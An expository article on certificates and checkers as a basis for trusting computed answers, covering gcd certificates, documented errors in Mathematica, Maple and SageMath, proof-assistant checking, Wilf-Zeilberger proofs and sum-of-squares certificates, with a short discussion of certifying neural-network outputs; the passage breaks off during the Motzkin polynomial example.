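# Certified symbolic computation as a model for trustworthy outputs from learned systems

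## Certificates, checkers and what they guarantee

Computer algebra is the use of software to do mathematics exactly. A computer algebra system keeps 1/3 as a fraction, whereas a pocket calculator rounds it to 0.3333 and carries the error into later calculations. The system also works exactly with whole numbers of any length, polynomials and formulas. People use well-known systems such as Mathematica, Maple and SageMath for tasks like factoring a polynomial or finding a formula for an integral. According to Davenport (2024), in *Proving an Execution of an Algorithm Correct?*, these programs have tens of millions of lines of code and a history of forty years or more.

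Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming mistakes. Mathematica, for example, has returned wrong determinants for matrices of integers. Users usually have no way of noticing such errors, because they rely on the software for answers they couldn't easily work out themselves. One remedy is for the program to return a certificate along with its answer. A certificate is a short piece of data that a second, much simpler program can use to confirm that this particular answer is correct.

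*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a long survey, describes how such algorithms work. The user supplies an input x, and the algorithm returns an answer y with a certificate w, also called a witness. A separate program, the checker C, reads x, y and w, accepts if w proves that y is a correct answer for x, and otherwise rejects. A specification defines correctness by stating precisely how answers must relate to inputs. Whatever produces y and w is called the prover, and it can be anything. The user has to understand why a valid w proves y correct, and has to trust C, but doesn't need to know how the prover found y or w.

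Two further conditions are harder to define precisely. Deciding whether w is valid should be trivial, and the proof that a valid w implies a correct y should be short. McConnell and colleagues use two bad designs to show why they want both. In the first, the certificate is a complete log of the program's computation. Anyone can replay the log, but doing so only shows that the program ran as written, and one would still have to prove the whole program correct to conclude that y is right. In the second, the certificate is empty and the checker tests directly whether y meets the specification. This leaves nothing to prove, but the checker may have to solve the original problem. They concede that where to draw the line between these extremes is "a matter of taste".

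### A worked example: the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder. For 252 and 198 it runs:

252 = 1·198 + 54
198 = 3·54 + 36
54 = 1·36 + 18
36 = 2·18 + 0

The last remainder above zero is 18, and the ordinary algorithm returns that number alone. The extended version also keeps track of how each remainder arises from the two starting numbers:

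54 = 252 − 198
36 = 198 − 3·54 = 4·198 − 3·252
18 = 54 − 36 = 4·252 − 5·198

The input x is the pair (252, 198), the answer y is 18, and the certificate w is the pair of multipliers (4, −5).

The checker first confirms that 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14·18 and 198 = 11·18. It then confirms that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Together these facts prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor. Let d be any common divisor, so that 252 = d·m and 198 = d·n for some whole numbers m and n. Then 18 = 4·d·m − 5·d·n = d·(4m − 5n), so d divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. (The checker must also check that the answer is positive, since −18 would pass both tests with the multipliers −4 and 5.) The proof doesn't depend on whether the multipliers came from Euclid's algorithm or a guess.

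The wrong answer 9 passes the division test, since 252 = 28·9 and 198 = 22·9. To pass the identity test, a prover would need whole numbers s and t with 252s + 198t = 9. But 252 and 198 are both multiples of 18, so 252s + 198t is always a multiple of 18, and 9 is not. No prover, however powerful, can produce a certificate for 9. The wrong answer 36 passes the identity test, since 8·252 − 10·198 = 36, but it fails the division test because it does not divide 198.

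The checker can also reject a correct answer. If the prover returns 18 with the multipliers (4, −4), the sum is 216, not 18, so the checker rejects. The user then knows there is an error, but not whether it is in the answer or only in the certificate.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of checking

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it. It is complete if every correct answer has some certificate that it accepts. The gcd checker has both properties. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat soundness as essential and completeness as merely desirable. This order seems right because a checker that accepts wrong answers defeats its purpose, though a sound checker can still be useless if it rejects everything. Designers sometimes give up completeness on purpose. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation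 of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for automatic rewrites of programs in Scratch, a teaching language. The checker rejects any rewrite it cannot confirm is valid, including some that are valid.

Some checkers make random choices, and for these, soundness means that the probability of accepting a wrong answer is at most a small, stated bound. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness so that the bound applies to every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, including one that has read the checker's code and has unlimited computing power.

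Checking a certificate must take less work than solving the problem. Otherwise, Amit and colleagues point out, the checker could carry out the honest prover's computation itself, and the certificate would serve no purpose. The gcd checker needs two divisions, two multiplications and an addition, however many rounds of division Euclid's algorithm took. A certificate can also reduce the work of checking a sorted list. Confirming that the output is in order takes one pass, but confirming that it contains the same items as the input is, according to Namjoshi and Zuck, essentially as hard as sorting. If the program also returns a table of each output item's position in the input, one more pass is enough to confirm that the items match.

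McConnell and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a checker needs some such extra data if checking is to be faster than solving the problem. If a checker could judge a bare "yes" or "no" faster than any program could find the answer, one could run it on both answers and keep the one it accepted. This would solve the problem faster than the fastest possible program, which is a contradiction.

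A checker should be simple as well as fast, because people have to trust it. McConnell and colleagues give line counts from LEDA, a library of algorithms for graphs and geometry that Mehlhorn and Näher built. One LEDA module, which finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. In the Scratch project, by contrast, the checker is larger than the untrusted part, with 9,921 lines against 5,352. That design is still useful because the untrusted part can grow without adding to what a reviewer must trust. But nobody can take in ten thousand lines at a glance, so the argument from simplicity is much weaker at that size.

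### Four kinds of assurance

Checking a certificate is one of several ways to gain confidence in a computed answer, and it is easy to confuse what each establishes. The most familiar is testing. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known and correct, and the developers tried the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Finding the bug took days. A test needs an input whose answer somebody already knows, and passing it is evidence about that input but at best encouraging about others.

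Proving the program correct covers every input. People do this with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A small program inside it, the kernel, checks every step. Davenport gives the ideal size of a kernel as hundreds of lines. The much larger body of code that helps people find proofs doesn't have to be trusted, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. A proof assistant therefore works like the gcd checker, with the formal proof as the certificate.

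Proving a whole program correct takes a lot of labour. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line component of a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) whose proof took about 10,000 lines of Coq and more than a person-year. The prospects are worse for computer algebra systems. Davenport thinks that proving a large program correct after it has been written is probably impossible, and that the program is probably incorrect anyway.

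Certifying one answer takes much less work than proving the whole program correct. Namjoshi and Zuck report that a certifying version of the same kind of compiler component needed 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of certification, because the year of proof work covered every future run, whereas a certifying program's output must be checked each time and may be rejected. When the check succeeds, the user has a guarantee that this particular answer is correct, even if the program that produced it is full of bugs. McConnell and colleagues call this instance correctness.

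The guarantee depends on the checker being correct, which can be proved with a proof assistant. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the survey, Mehlhorn recalls that until 2011, when asked who checks the checker, he answered that checkers are so simple. Since then he and others have proved some of them correct. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports such a proof for a version of LEDA's 26-line checker, which is short enough to make a proof feasible, unlike the whole library.

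A kernel can also check certificates directly. *Kernel-Checked Frontier Certificates for Erdős Problem 414* (2026) concerns a process that starts from a whole number, adds the number of its divisors, and repeats. The question is whether any two starting points eventually reach a common number. For starting points below a chosen bound, the certificate lists numbers with their divisor counts and a factorisation to support each count. For instance, 198 = 2·3²·11 has 2·3·2 = 12 divisors, so 198 leads to 210. The proof assistant re-proves that the factors are prime, and its kernel replays the whole list, so a wrong entry makes the check fail.

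Neural networks are usually judged by average accuracy, the share of a large set of test questions they answer correctly. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) describes a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned to predict gcds from pairs of numbers below one million in decimal notation. It was right on 84.7% of test pairs. Yet it could correctly predict only 13 of the gcd values up to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100, all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. The score is high because small gcds are common; about 61% of random pairs have gcd 1. The model gets every pair with gcd 3 or gcd 18 wrong, so despite its high average accuracy it would give a wrong answer for 252 and 198, the pair in the worked example.

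Later models are far better at arithmetic, but a higher average accuracy still doesn't establish that a particular answer is correct. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the reply 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions, which may not resemble the student's. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, since a model can also produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

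Of the four, only a certificate gives the student a guarantee about this answer without any trust in its source. Tests concern other inputs, accuracy scores are averages over many inputs, and a correctness proof has to be about the program that produced the answer. Such a proof is seldom available for a neural network. A conventional program usually implements a method that somebody has proved correct on paper, so the doubt is about the coding. A trained network consists of numerical weights adjusted until the outputs mostly fit the examples, and in general there is no proved method behind it. The checker works the same way in both cases. McConnell and colleagues note that certificates protect against incorrect algorithms as well as incorrect programs. The pair (4, −5) proves that the gcd is 18 whether Euclid's algorithm or a network produced it.

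A network may not be able to write such pairs reliably, but Amit and colleagues have trained models to do so. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the name certifiable machine learning for systems that return a checkable certificate with each result. All of this requires a specification. The one for the gcd fits in a sentence, but many of the tasks people give to neural networks have no written specification. Namjoshi and Zuck list it as an open question how to certify a model when the specification is imprecise or incomplete.

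## Errors in computer algebra systems and the responses to them

In 2013 the Spanish mathematicians Durán, Pérez and Varona discovered that Mathematica could get exact calculations with whole numbers badly wrong. *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014), published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, describes the discovery. They were working on determinants. A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, called a matrix, by adding and subtracting products of its entries. In 1961 Karlin and Szegő had proved that certain determinants built from polynomials are always positive. Durán, Pérez and Varona hoped to extend this result to a wider class, and searched by computer for a negative determinant, which would disprove the extension. They chose inputs that kept every number whole, so that rounding couldn't affect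 the results.

One of the mathematicians found apparent counterexamples using Mathematica, but another checked them in Maple and found that they weren't counterexamples. After going over their algorithms from scratch, the mathematicians concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which had already been proved. It also gave different outputs when they ran the same program on the same input.

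The three mathematicians' research problem was too complicated to convince others of the error, so they built a simpler demonstration. They filled a 14×14 matrix with random whole numbers between −99 and 99 and multiplied each column by a power of 10, from 10^123 for the first to 10^1412 for the last. They added a matrix of random whole numbers between −999 and 999 so that the entries wouldn't all end in long runs of zeros. When they asked Mathematica 9.0.1 for the determinant twice, it returned about −3.26·10^9768 and then −8.16·10^9768. The true value is about 1.95·10^9762, which they obtained with both Maple and SageMath, according to an earlier version of their article, *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013). Both of Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. A quick check would almost certainly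 have exposed either error: compute the determinant modulo one random prime and compare it with the remainder when Mathematica's answer is divided by that prime.

The trio reported the error on 7 October 2013. Wolfram Research, the maker of Mathematica, replied that there did appear to be "a serious mistake". When version 10 came out on 29 June 2014, the random matrices no longer triggered the error, but matrices from the trio's own research still did. Daniel Lichtblau, a Wolfram developer speaking only for himself, discussed the error in a thread on the company's forum with the same title as the article, *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*. He explained that the first report had led Wolfram to a typing mistake in the code, which version 10 corrected, but that this mistake had hidden a deeper fault. Wolfram learned of the deeper fault only in August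 2014, again from the trio, and repaired it in version 10.0.2, more than a year after the first report. Lichtblau attributes the fault to a newer and faster method for determinants and says that it did not appear until version 9, but the trio had also found wrong answers in version 8, which dates from 2010.

The team discovered the error only because one member happened to use Maple and a published theorem contradicted some of the output. Someone who needed a single large determinant for another purpose would have had no warning.

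### Other documented errors

Some errors occur on very simple problems. McConnell and colleagues report asking Mathematica 4.2 for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. No such x exists, but the system returned 2. When asked for the largest such x, it reported that the problem was unbounded and returned infinity.

The planarity program in LEDA, which classified a planar graph as non-planar, incorrectly implemented a correct algorithm. Published algorithms can also be wrong. McConnell and colleagues mention a 1973 method for deciding whether a graph is triconnected, meaning that it stays in one piece when any two points are removed. Gutwenger and Mutzel implemented the method in 2000, found that it accepted some graphs that aren't triconnected, and published a correction.

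Many of the recorded errors concern integrals. Harrison (1994), in *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, shows Maple returning 0 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1. Since √(x²) is the absolute value of x, the correct answer is 1. In other cases the formula is right but its conditions are wrong. Durán and colleagues report that Mathematica gave 6/(9 − 10p² + p⁴) for the integral of e^(−pt)·sinh³(t) over all positive t, with the condition that p is between 0 and 1. The formula holds only for p above 3. At p = 1/2 it gives about 0.91, but the true integral is infinite.

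A reviewer of their article supplied a more troubling example, the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| with x and y both running from 0 to 1. Mathematica and Maple both returned 0, which is impossible because the integrand is positive almost everywhere. The integral comes from research on random walks, where it gives a walker's average distance from the starting point after two steps of length 1, each in a random direction. *Some Arithmetic Properties of Short Random Walk Integrals* defines a family of such integrals for walks of n steps. Borwein (2015), in *Moments and Densities of Short Random Walks in all Dimensions*, lists the wrong answer for Mathematica 7 to 10 and Maple 13 to 18.

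The correct value is 4/π, or about 1.27, and can be derived in a few lines. Only the angle between the two steps matters, so one can fix the direction of the second step and integrate |1 + e^(2πix)| over x alone. This equals 2·|cos(πx)|, which integrates to 4/π from 0 to 1. Lichtblau also obtained 4/π from Mathematica by specifying during the inner integration that y lies between 0 and 1.

### Repairs and more tests

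Developers mostly respond to errors by fixing them and testing more. In the forum thread, another Wolfram employee, Andre Kuzniarek, quotes the founder as saying that the company runs "millions and millions of tests" on every version. Those tests missed the determinant error, presumably because none used the kind of matrix that triggered it.

People outside the companies also test the systems. Abbasi (2025), in *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*, lists repeated rounds of integration software tests, the latest from summer 2024. Rubi, a program that integrates by applying a large set of rules, comes with a shared test suite and a grading scheme. A system gets a B if its answer is more than twice as long as the best known one, and an F if it crashes or finds no answer within 120 seconds. Such tests are good for comparing systems, but they provide little evidence about an integral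 that isn't in the suite.

A failed test can also be hard to interpret. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (2022) describes tests of Maple and Mathematica against a large reference collection of formulas. For each formula, the testers had the system evaluate the difference between the two sides at many values of the variables. A nonzero result pointed to an error somewhere. Mathematica's developers confirmed some discrepancies as bugs, but others came from the testing method.

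Fixing an error can also remove correct answers. One of the integrals that Durán and colleagues list has a real, positive integrand, yet Mathematica gave a complex number as the answer. Lichtblau explains that the system finds a general formula, looks for points between the two limits where that formula jumps, and subtracts the values at the ends if it finds none. For formulas of this type, he calls finding the jumps "borderline hopeless". Wolfram's developers therefore changed the test version to return such integrals unevaluated. Mathematica had been integrating the same function correctly from 0 to 1, because the jump lies above 1, but after the change it no longer did. The developers had no way to tell whether a particular answer was right, so they could not remove the wrong answers without losing correct ones.

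### Comparing two systems

Durán and colleagues advise mathematicians to use at least two systems whenever they can't easily verify an answer without a computer. This would catch the determinant error, but not the error in the double integral, where Mathematica and Maple both gave the same wrong answer, 0. Agreement is good evidence only if the two systems are unlikely to make the same mistake. Users can't judge that when the algorithms are hidden from them, as Durán and colleagues complain is the case with commercial systems.

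If the systems disagree, the user still has to find out which one is wrong. The trio could do so because they had a theorem to compare with. Even a single system can give conflicting answers, as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk show in *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover* (2007). They used Maple to integrate e^(−(x−1)²)/√x over all positive x. Maple gave 0.41 when it found a formula and evaluated it, but 1.97, the correct value, when it estimated the integral numerically. A second computation is a useful check, particularly if it uses a different method, but it doesn't prove that the result is correct.

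### Opening the source code

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016), who all use and develop SageMath, reply to the trio on behalf of open-source software. SageMath, whose code anyone can read, computes the trio's determinant correctly. But the developers admit that open source "is not a panacea", and they describe a determinant bug in SageMath to show how its community handles one.

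In January 2013 a user noticed that SageMath 5.6 never finished computing the determinant of a large integer matrix. For matrices larger than 50×50, the system used a method that picks a random integer vector v and solves Ax = v exactly, where A is the matrix. The least common multiple of the denominators in x always divides the determinant, and the remaining factor is very probably tiny. The program finds this factor by computing the determinant modulo a few primes.

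For example, let A have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so its determinant is 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. With v = (1, 0), the solution is x = (2/5, −1/5), so d is 5 and no factor is missing. With v = (1, 2), the solution is x = (0, 1), so d is 1 and the missing factor is 5.

The bug was in this last step. A recent change elsewhere in SageMath had altered which primes counted as large. For large primes, the program computed the determinant modulo the prime by calling the routine for whole-number determinants. That routine called the modulo-prime routine again, so the two called each other endlessly. Demeyer found that this happened only for matrix sizes from 51 to 63. Another developer approved his correction two days after the report, and a release containing it followed within a month.

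(A random choice like this one might also explain why Mathematica gave different answers for the same matrix. The trio's two wrong values differ by a factor of exactly 2.5 in all the digits they printed, as one would expect if the program had combined different values of d with the same wrong factor. Lichtblau doesn't name the method that Mathematica used, however, so this is a guess.)

Two days is a much faster response than more than a year, but the two bugs were not equally easy to notice. A program that never finishes is obviously broken, whereas Mathematica returned plausible numbers. Open code helps people find the cause of a known error and see whether anybody is fixing it, but it is much less useful for revealing that an answer is wrong. The SageMath developers relied on tests to catch wrong answers. They added tests on random matrices up to 80×80 and a check that the determinant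 of A² is the square of the determinant of A, although a program that always answered 1 would pass that check. Demeyer and colleagues say that automatic tests covered about 94% of SageMath's functions.

### Proving the whole system correct

Davenport doubts that anyone can rule out errors by proving an entire large program correct after it has been written. He accepts that people have proved properties of programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, such as one used in British air traffic control, but they constructed those proofs along with the programs, which the developers of computer algebra systems did not do. Davenport gives the example of WebTarski, a tool for questions about polynomial inequalities, which still relies on Fortran code from the 1970s that was translated into C and then into a language for web browsers. Commercial systems pose a further obstacle because outsiders can't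 read their code.

Another approach is to build a new system that proves its results. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk built a small computer algebra system inside HOL Light, a proof assistant, so that every simplification comes with a theorem stating that it is valid. The user types formulas much as in Maple. The system simplifies √(x·x) to |x|, and it doesn't reduce x/x to 1 because x might be 0. Once the user adds the assumption x > 1, it simplifies the first to x and the second to 1. Requiring a theorem for each step prevents errors from forgotten conditions, like the one in the sinh³ integral. But Kaliszyk and Wiedijk describe their system as a proof of concept, and speed was not a priority. To match Mathematica, someone would have to rewrite algorithms developed over decades so that each produced a proof as it ran.

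### Demanding a certificate with each answer

The remaining response, which Davenport calls "plan B", is to leave the program as it is and establish that each answer is correct. McConnell and colleagues trace the idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication. The modern theory began with Blum and Kannan's papers of 1989 and 1995. Their checker takes a program P and one input, and it can make random choices and run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must reject if P's answer on the given input is wrong and accept if P is correct on all inputs. If P is right on this input but wrong on some others, the checker may accept or reject.

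This approach works with existing programs because P only has to supply its usual answers. McConnell and colleagues object that it leaves too much of the work to the checker. Blum and Kannan mention that extra output could make checking easier, but they don't pursue the idea. They also allow complicated checkers but assume that these contain no mistakes.

Harrison and Théry applied the same principle directly to computer algebra. They connected Maple to HOL, another proof assistant, so that HOL could send questions to Maple. Harrison's 1994 slides list three ways to treat the replies: trust them completely, accept them but label every theorem that depends on them, or trust nothing and check each reply. Harrison and Théry chose the third. In one example, Maple gives the integral of sin³(u) from 0 to t as

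−(1/3)·sin²t·cos t − (2/3)·cos t + 2/3.

To check Maple's integral of sin³t, HOL differentiates it, which should give back sin³t. Neither HOL nor Maple can simplify the derivative to sin³t. HOL then substitutes x for sin t and y for cos t, subtracts x³, and passes the result to Maple to factor. Maple returns −(2/3)·x·(y² + x² − 1). HOL confirms this factorisation by multiplying it out, and the last bracket is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1, which completes the proof. Maple did the difficult steps, integration and factorisation, but HOL checked both, so the proof does not rely on Maple being correct.

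*A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (Harrison and Théry, 1998) presents this as a general method, a "systematic separation of search for a solution and checking the solution". Harrison names equations, factorisation and integrals as areas where answers are easy to check. The method requires little work because it leaves Maple unchanged, but for the same reason it can only use answers that HOL can check without further help from the algorithm that found them.

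Mehlhorn and Näher, the developers of LEDA, went further and changed the algorithms. The planarity error of 1993 persuaded them that a program should justify its answers in a form that users can easily check. Their program already did this for planar graphs by returning a drawing, but for non-planar graphs it reported only that no planar drawing existed. Kuratowski's theorem states that every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings, so such a pattern can serve as a certificate. In 1994 they added a very simple method for finding one. The program goes through the connections in the graph and deletes each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. One of the patterns remains at the end.

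This was slow, since the running time grew with the square of the graph's size, while the original test's grew linearly. They later found a certifying method whose running time also grew linearly. Mehlhorn dates the decision to make certificates a design principle for all of LEDA to 1995, and by 2014 most of its programs were certifying.

How much certification slows an algorithm depends on the problem. McConnell and colleagues report that for some standard graph problems the best known algorithms already produce a certificate, and checking it takes negligible time. For planarity, certification multiplies the running time by between 2 and 10. In 2010 the best certifying algorithm for triconnectivity was still much slower on large graphs than the ordinary one. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* (Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah, 2013) described a certifying algorithm that runs in linear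 time. On graphs that aren't triconnected, it ran faster than the standard test.

### How far mainstream systems have adopted certificates

The large computer algebra systems have not followed LEDA's example. Davenport, who was publishing on integration algorithms in 1981, remarked in 2024 that certifying single answers "isn't as new" as he had thought. He knows of no program for factoring polynomials that gives any evidence that its factors can't be split further, although he thinks that in many cases such a program could do so fairly easily. By contrast, the annual competition for solvers of logical formulas has required proofs of negative answers since at least 2016.

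The determinant errors didn't change this. Wolfram's developers fixed their code, and SageMath's developers fixed theirs and added tests. Neither group reports adding a certificate. A user can still check some answers independently, as Harrison and Théry did with Maple's integral, but has to know how and make the effort.

Careful users therefore still rely on testing. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a project in which researchers tried every new tool on a solved problem before applying it to an open one. One tool, a computer algebra library's routine for simplifying sums and integrals in several variables, failed on the examples in the library's documentation. Without the trial run, the researchers would have blamed the failure on the mathematics.

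## Answers that can be checked by an algebraic identity

Harrison and Théry finished checking Maple's integral by multiplying out a factorisation and comparing the result with the original. Many certificates in algebra work like this. The prover supplies extra polynomials or fractions, and the checker expands both sides of an equation containing them. The gcd certificate is a simple case, with multipliers (4, −5) and the equation 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Finding the extra data may take a long search, but expanding the equation takes only addition and multiplication.

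### Consequences of polynomial equations

Suppose that the polynomials f₁, …, fₘ are all zero at some point, and someone claims that another polynomial p must be zero there too. One way to prove this is to find polynomials q₁, …, qₘ such that

p = q₁·f₁ + … + qₘ·fₘ.

Wherever all the f's are zero, the right-hand side is zero, so p is too. The set of all such sums is the ideal generated by the f's, and deciding whether p belongs to it is the ideal membership problem. The multipliers q₁, …, qₘ are the certificate that p belongs to the ideal.

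Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean*, use the equations x + y + z = 0, xy + yz + zx = 0 and xyz = 1 as an example. Let f₁ = x + y + z, f₂ = xy + yz + zx and f₃ = xyz − 1. Every solution has z³ = 1, and the multipliers z², −z and 1 prove it:

z³ − 1 = z²·f₁ − z·f₂ + f₃.

The three products on the right are xz² + yz² + z³, −xyz − yz² − xz² and xyz − 1. When the checker adds them, everything cancels except z³ − 1.

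A certificate of this kind can also prove that equations have no solution. The equations xy = 1 and x = 0 contradict each other, and the certificate is

1 = y·x − (xy − 1).

At a solution, x and xy − 1 would both be zero, so the identity would give 1 = 0.

The usual way to find the multipliers is to compute a Gröbner basis, which is another set of polynomials that generates the same ideal. When p is divided by several polynomials in turn, the remainder generally depends on their order. With a Gröbner basis the remainder is the same in any order, and it is zero exactly when p is in the ideal. For the three equations above, a Gröbner basis is x + y + z, y² + yz + z² and z³ − 1. Computing such a basis can be extremely slow, and in the worst case the multipliers are too long to write down. Checking the multipliers does not involve Gröbner bases, so a neural network could also supply them.

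### Formulas for sums

The binomial coefficient C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Adding these numbers for k from 0 to n gives 2ⁿ. Wilf and Zeilberger (1990), in *Rational functions certify combinatorial identities*, introduced a method that proves many such identities, each with a single rational function of n and k as its certificate.

The method starts by dividing by the claimed answer. With F(n,k) = C(n,k)/2ⁿ, the claim becomes that the values F(n,0), F(n,1), …, F(n,n) add up to 1 for every n. The certificate is

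R(n,k) = −k / (2(n−k+1)).

Let G(n,k) = R(n,k)·F(n,k), which simplifies to −C(n,k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹. The checker has to confirm that

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k).

Dividing both sides by F(n,k) removes the binomial coefficients and the powers of 2, because F(n+1,k)/F(n,k) is (n+1)/(2(n−k+1)) and F(n,k+1)/F(n,k) is (n−k)/(k+1). The left side becomes (n+1)/(2(n−k+1)) − 1 and the right side becomes −1/2 + k/(2(n−k+1)). Both equal (2k−n−1)/(2(n−k+1)).

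The rest of the proof is the same for every identity of this type. We sum the equation over k from 0 to n+1. On the right, each intermediate value of G occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to G(n,n+2) − G(n,0). Both terms are zero, so the values of F have the same total for n+1 as for n. The total is 1 for n = 0, so it is 1 for every n.

For n = 2 the numbers are:

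| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(3,k) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| F(2,k) | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 |
| F(3,k) − F(2,k) | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| G(2,k) | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

Each entry in the third row is the step from one value of G to the next. The steps sum to zero because G starts and ends at zero. Alongside the identity, the reference page *Wilf-Zeilberger pairs* lists the separate requirement that G(n,k) tend to 0 as k goes to plus or minus infinity.

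Harrison (2014), in *Formal proofs of hypergeometric sums*, explains where the fraction R comes from. An older method, Gosper's algorithm, takes a sequence of terms and looks for a second sequence whose successive differences are those terms. It works with sequences in which the ratio of neighbouring terms is a fraction of polynomials. For C(n,k) no suitable second sequence exists, so Wilf and Zeilberger apply the algorithm to F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) instead. To prove that the squares C(n,k)² add up to C(2n,n), the algorithm finds

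R(n,k) = −k²(3n−2k+3) / (2(n−k+1)²(2n+1)).

Few people would guess this fraction, but checking it takes the same steps as before.

### When a denominator is zero

In *A=B*, the standard textbook on these methods, Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997) joke that "your pet chimpanzee could check out the equation". Harrison quotes this and calls it "much too glib". He had trouble carrying out such checks in a proof assistant, partly because the certificates often have denominators that are zero for some values of n and k.

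The certificate for 2ⁿ has this problem. When k = n+1, the denominator of R(n,k) and the value of F(n,k) are both zero, so the product R·F is undefined. The table gives G(2,3) as −1/8 only because the formula for G was simplified before substituting k = 3. If a checker instead took G(2,3) to be 0 because F(2,3) is 0, summing the identity over k = 0, 1 and 2 would give G(2,3) − G(2,0) = 0 on the right. The checker would then conclude that 1/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 2/8 + 4/8 + 2/8, or 7/8 = 1.

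Chyzak, Mahboubi and colleagues (2014), in *A Computer-Algebra-Based Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)*, had to deal with this on a much larger scale. The number ζ(3) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, and Apéry announced in 1978 that it is irrational. His lecture left many claims unproved, and other mathematicians needed two months to verify the argument. The hardest claim was that two particular sequences obey the same recurrence, a rule that gives each term from the two before it. One of the sequences adds up C(n,k)²·C(n+k,k)² over k and begins 1, 5, 73. The recurrence is

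(n+2)³·aₙ₊₂ − (17n²+51n+39)(2n+3)·aₙ₊₁ + (n+1)³·aₙ = 0.

For n = 0 this gives 8·73 − 117·5 + 1 = 0, as it should.

Chyzak and colleagues used a more general form of telescoping in Maple to find the recurrences, then proved them in Coq. They found that Maple's calculations ignore zero denominators. They illustrate the problem with Pascal's rule, C(n+1,k+1) = C(n,k+1) + C(n,k). One can "almost prove" the rule by rewriting every term as a fraction times C(n,k) and canceling the fractions. But the rewriting divides by k+1 and by n−k, so the proof does not cover k = −1 or k = n. The rule also holds in those cases, but they have to be proved separately.

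Chyzak and colleagues therefore attached conditions to each recurrence that state for which n and k it holds. When they added up a telescoping identity, they had to account for the excluded points as extra terms. Maple generated the recurrences automatically, but the team wrote the conditions by hand and considered automating this step out of reach. They remark that their experience contradicts a common belief among computer algebra researchers that such checks can run automatically. (Their proof also assumed a bound on the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n. Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote (2021), in *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)*, later presented a complete version.)

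To deal with the zeros, Harrison instead replaced factorials with the gamma function, which extends them to non-integers, and obtained the values at the troublesome points as limits.

### Polynomials that are never negative

To show that a polynomial is never negative for real inputs, it is enough to write it as a sum of squares. For example,

2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)².

The certificate consists of the polynomials x and x − y, which the checker squares and adds. *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* (Lewis and Wu, 2021) describes how Lean can get such a certificate from Mathematica. To prove that x² − 2x + 1 is never negative, Lean sends the polynomial to Mathematica, which factors it as (x − 1)². Lean then confirms the factorisation and uses the fact that squares aren't negative.

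For larger polynomials, the prover usually finds the squares with semidefinite programming, a form of numerical optimisation. The results are approximate, so the prover has to turn them into exact fractions before the identity can hold. This step can fail and leave no certificate, but the checker will reject a bad approximation.

Sums of squares have a more basic limitation, which is that some polynomials are never negative and yet aren't sums of squares. Motzkin published the first explicit example in 1967:

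M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative because the average of three nonnegative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. Here the three numbers are x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1. Their product is x⁶y⁶, whose cube root is x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y².

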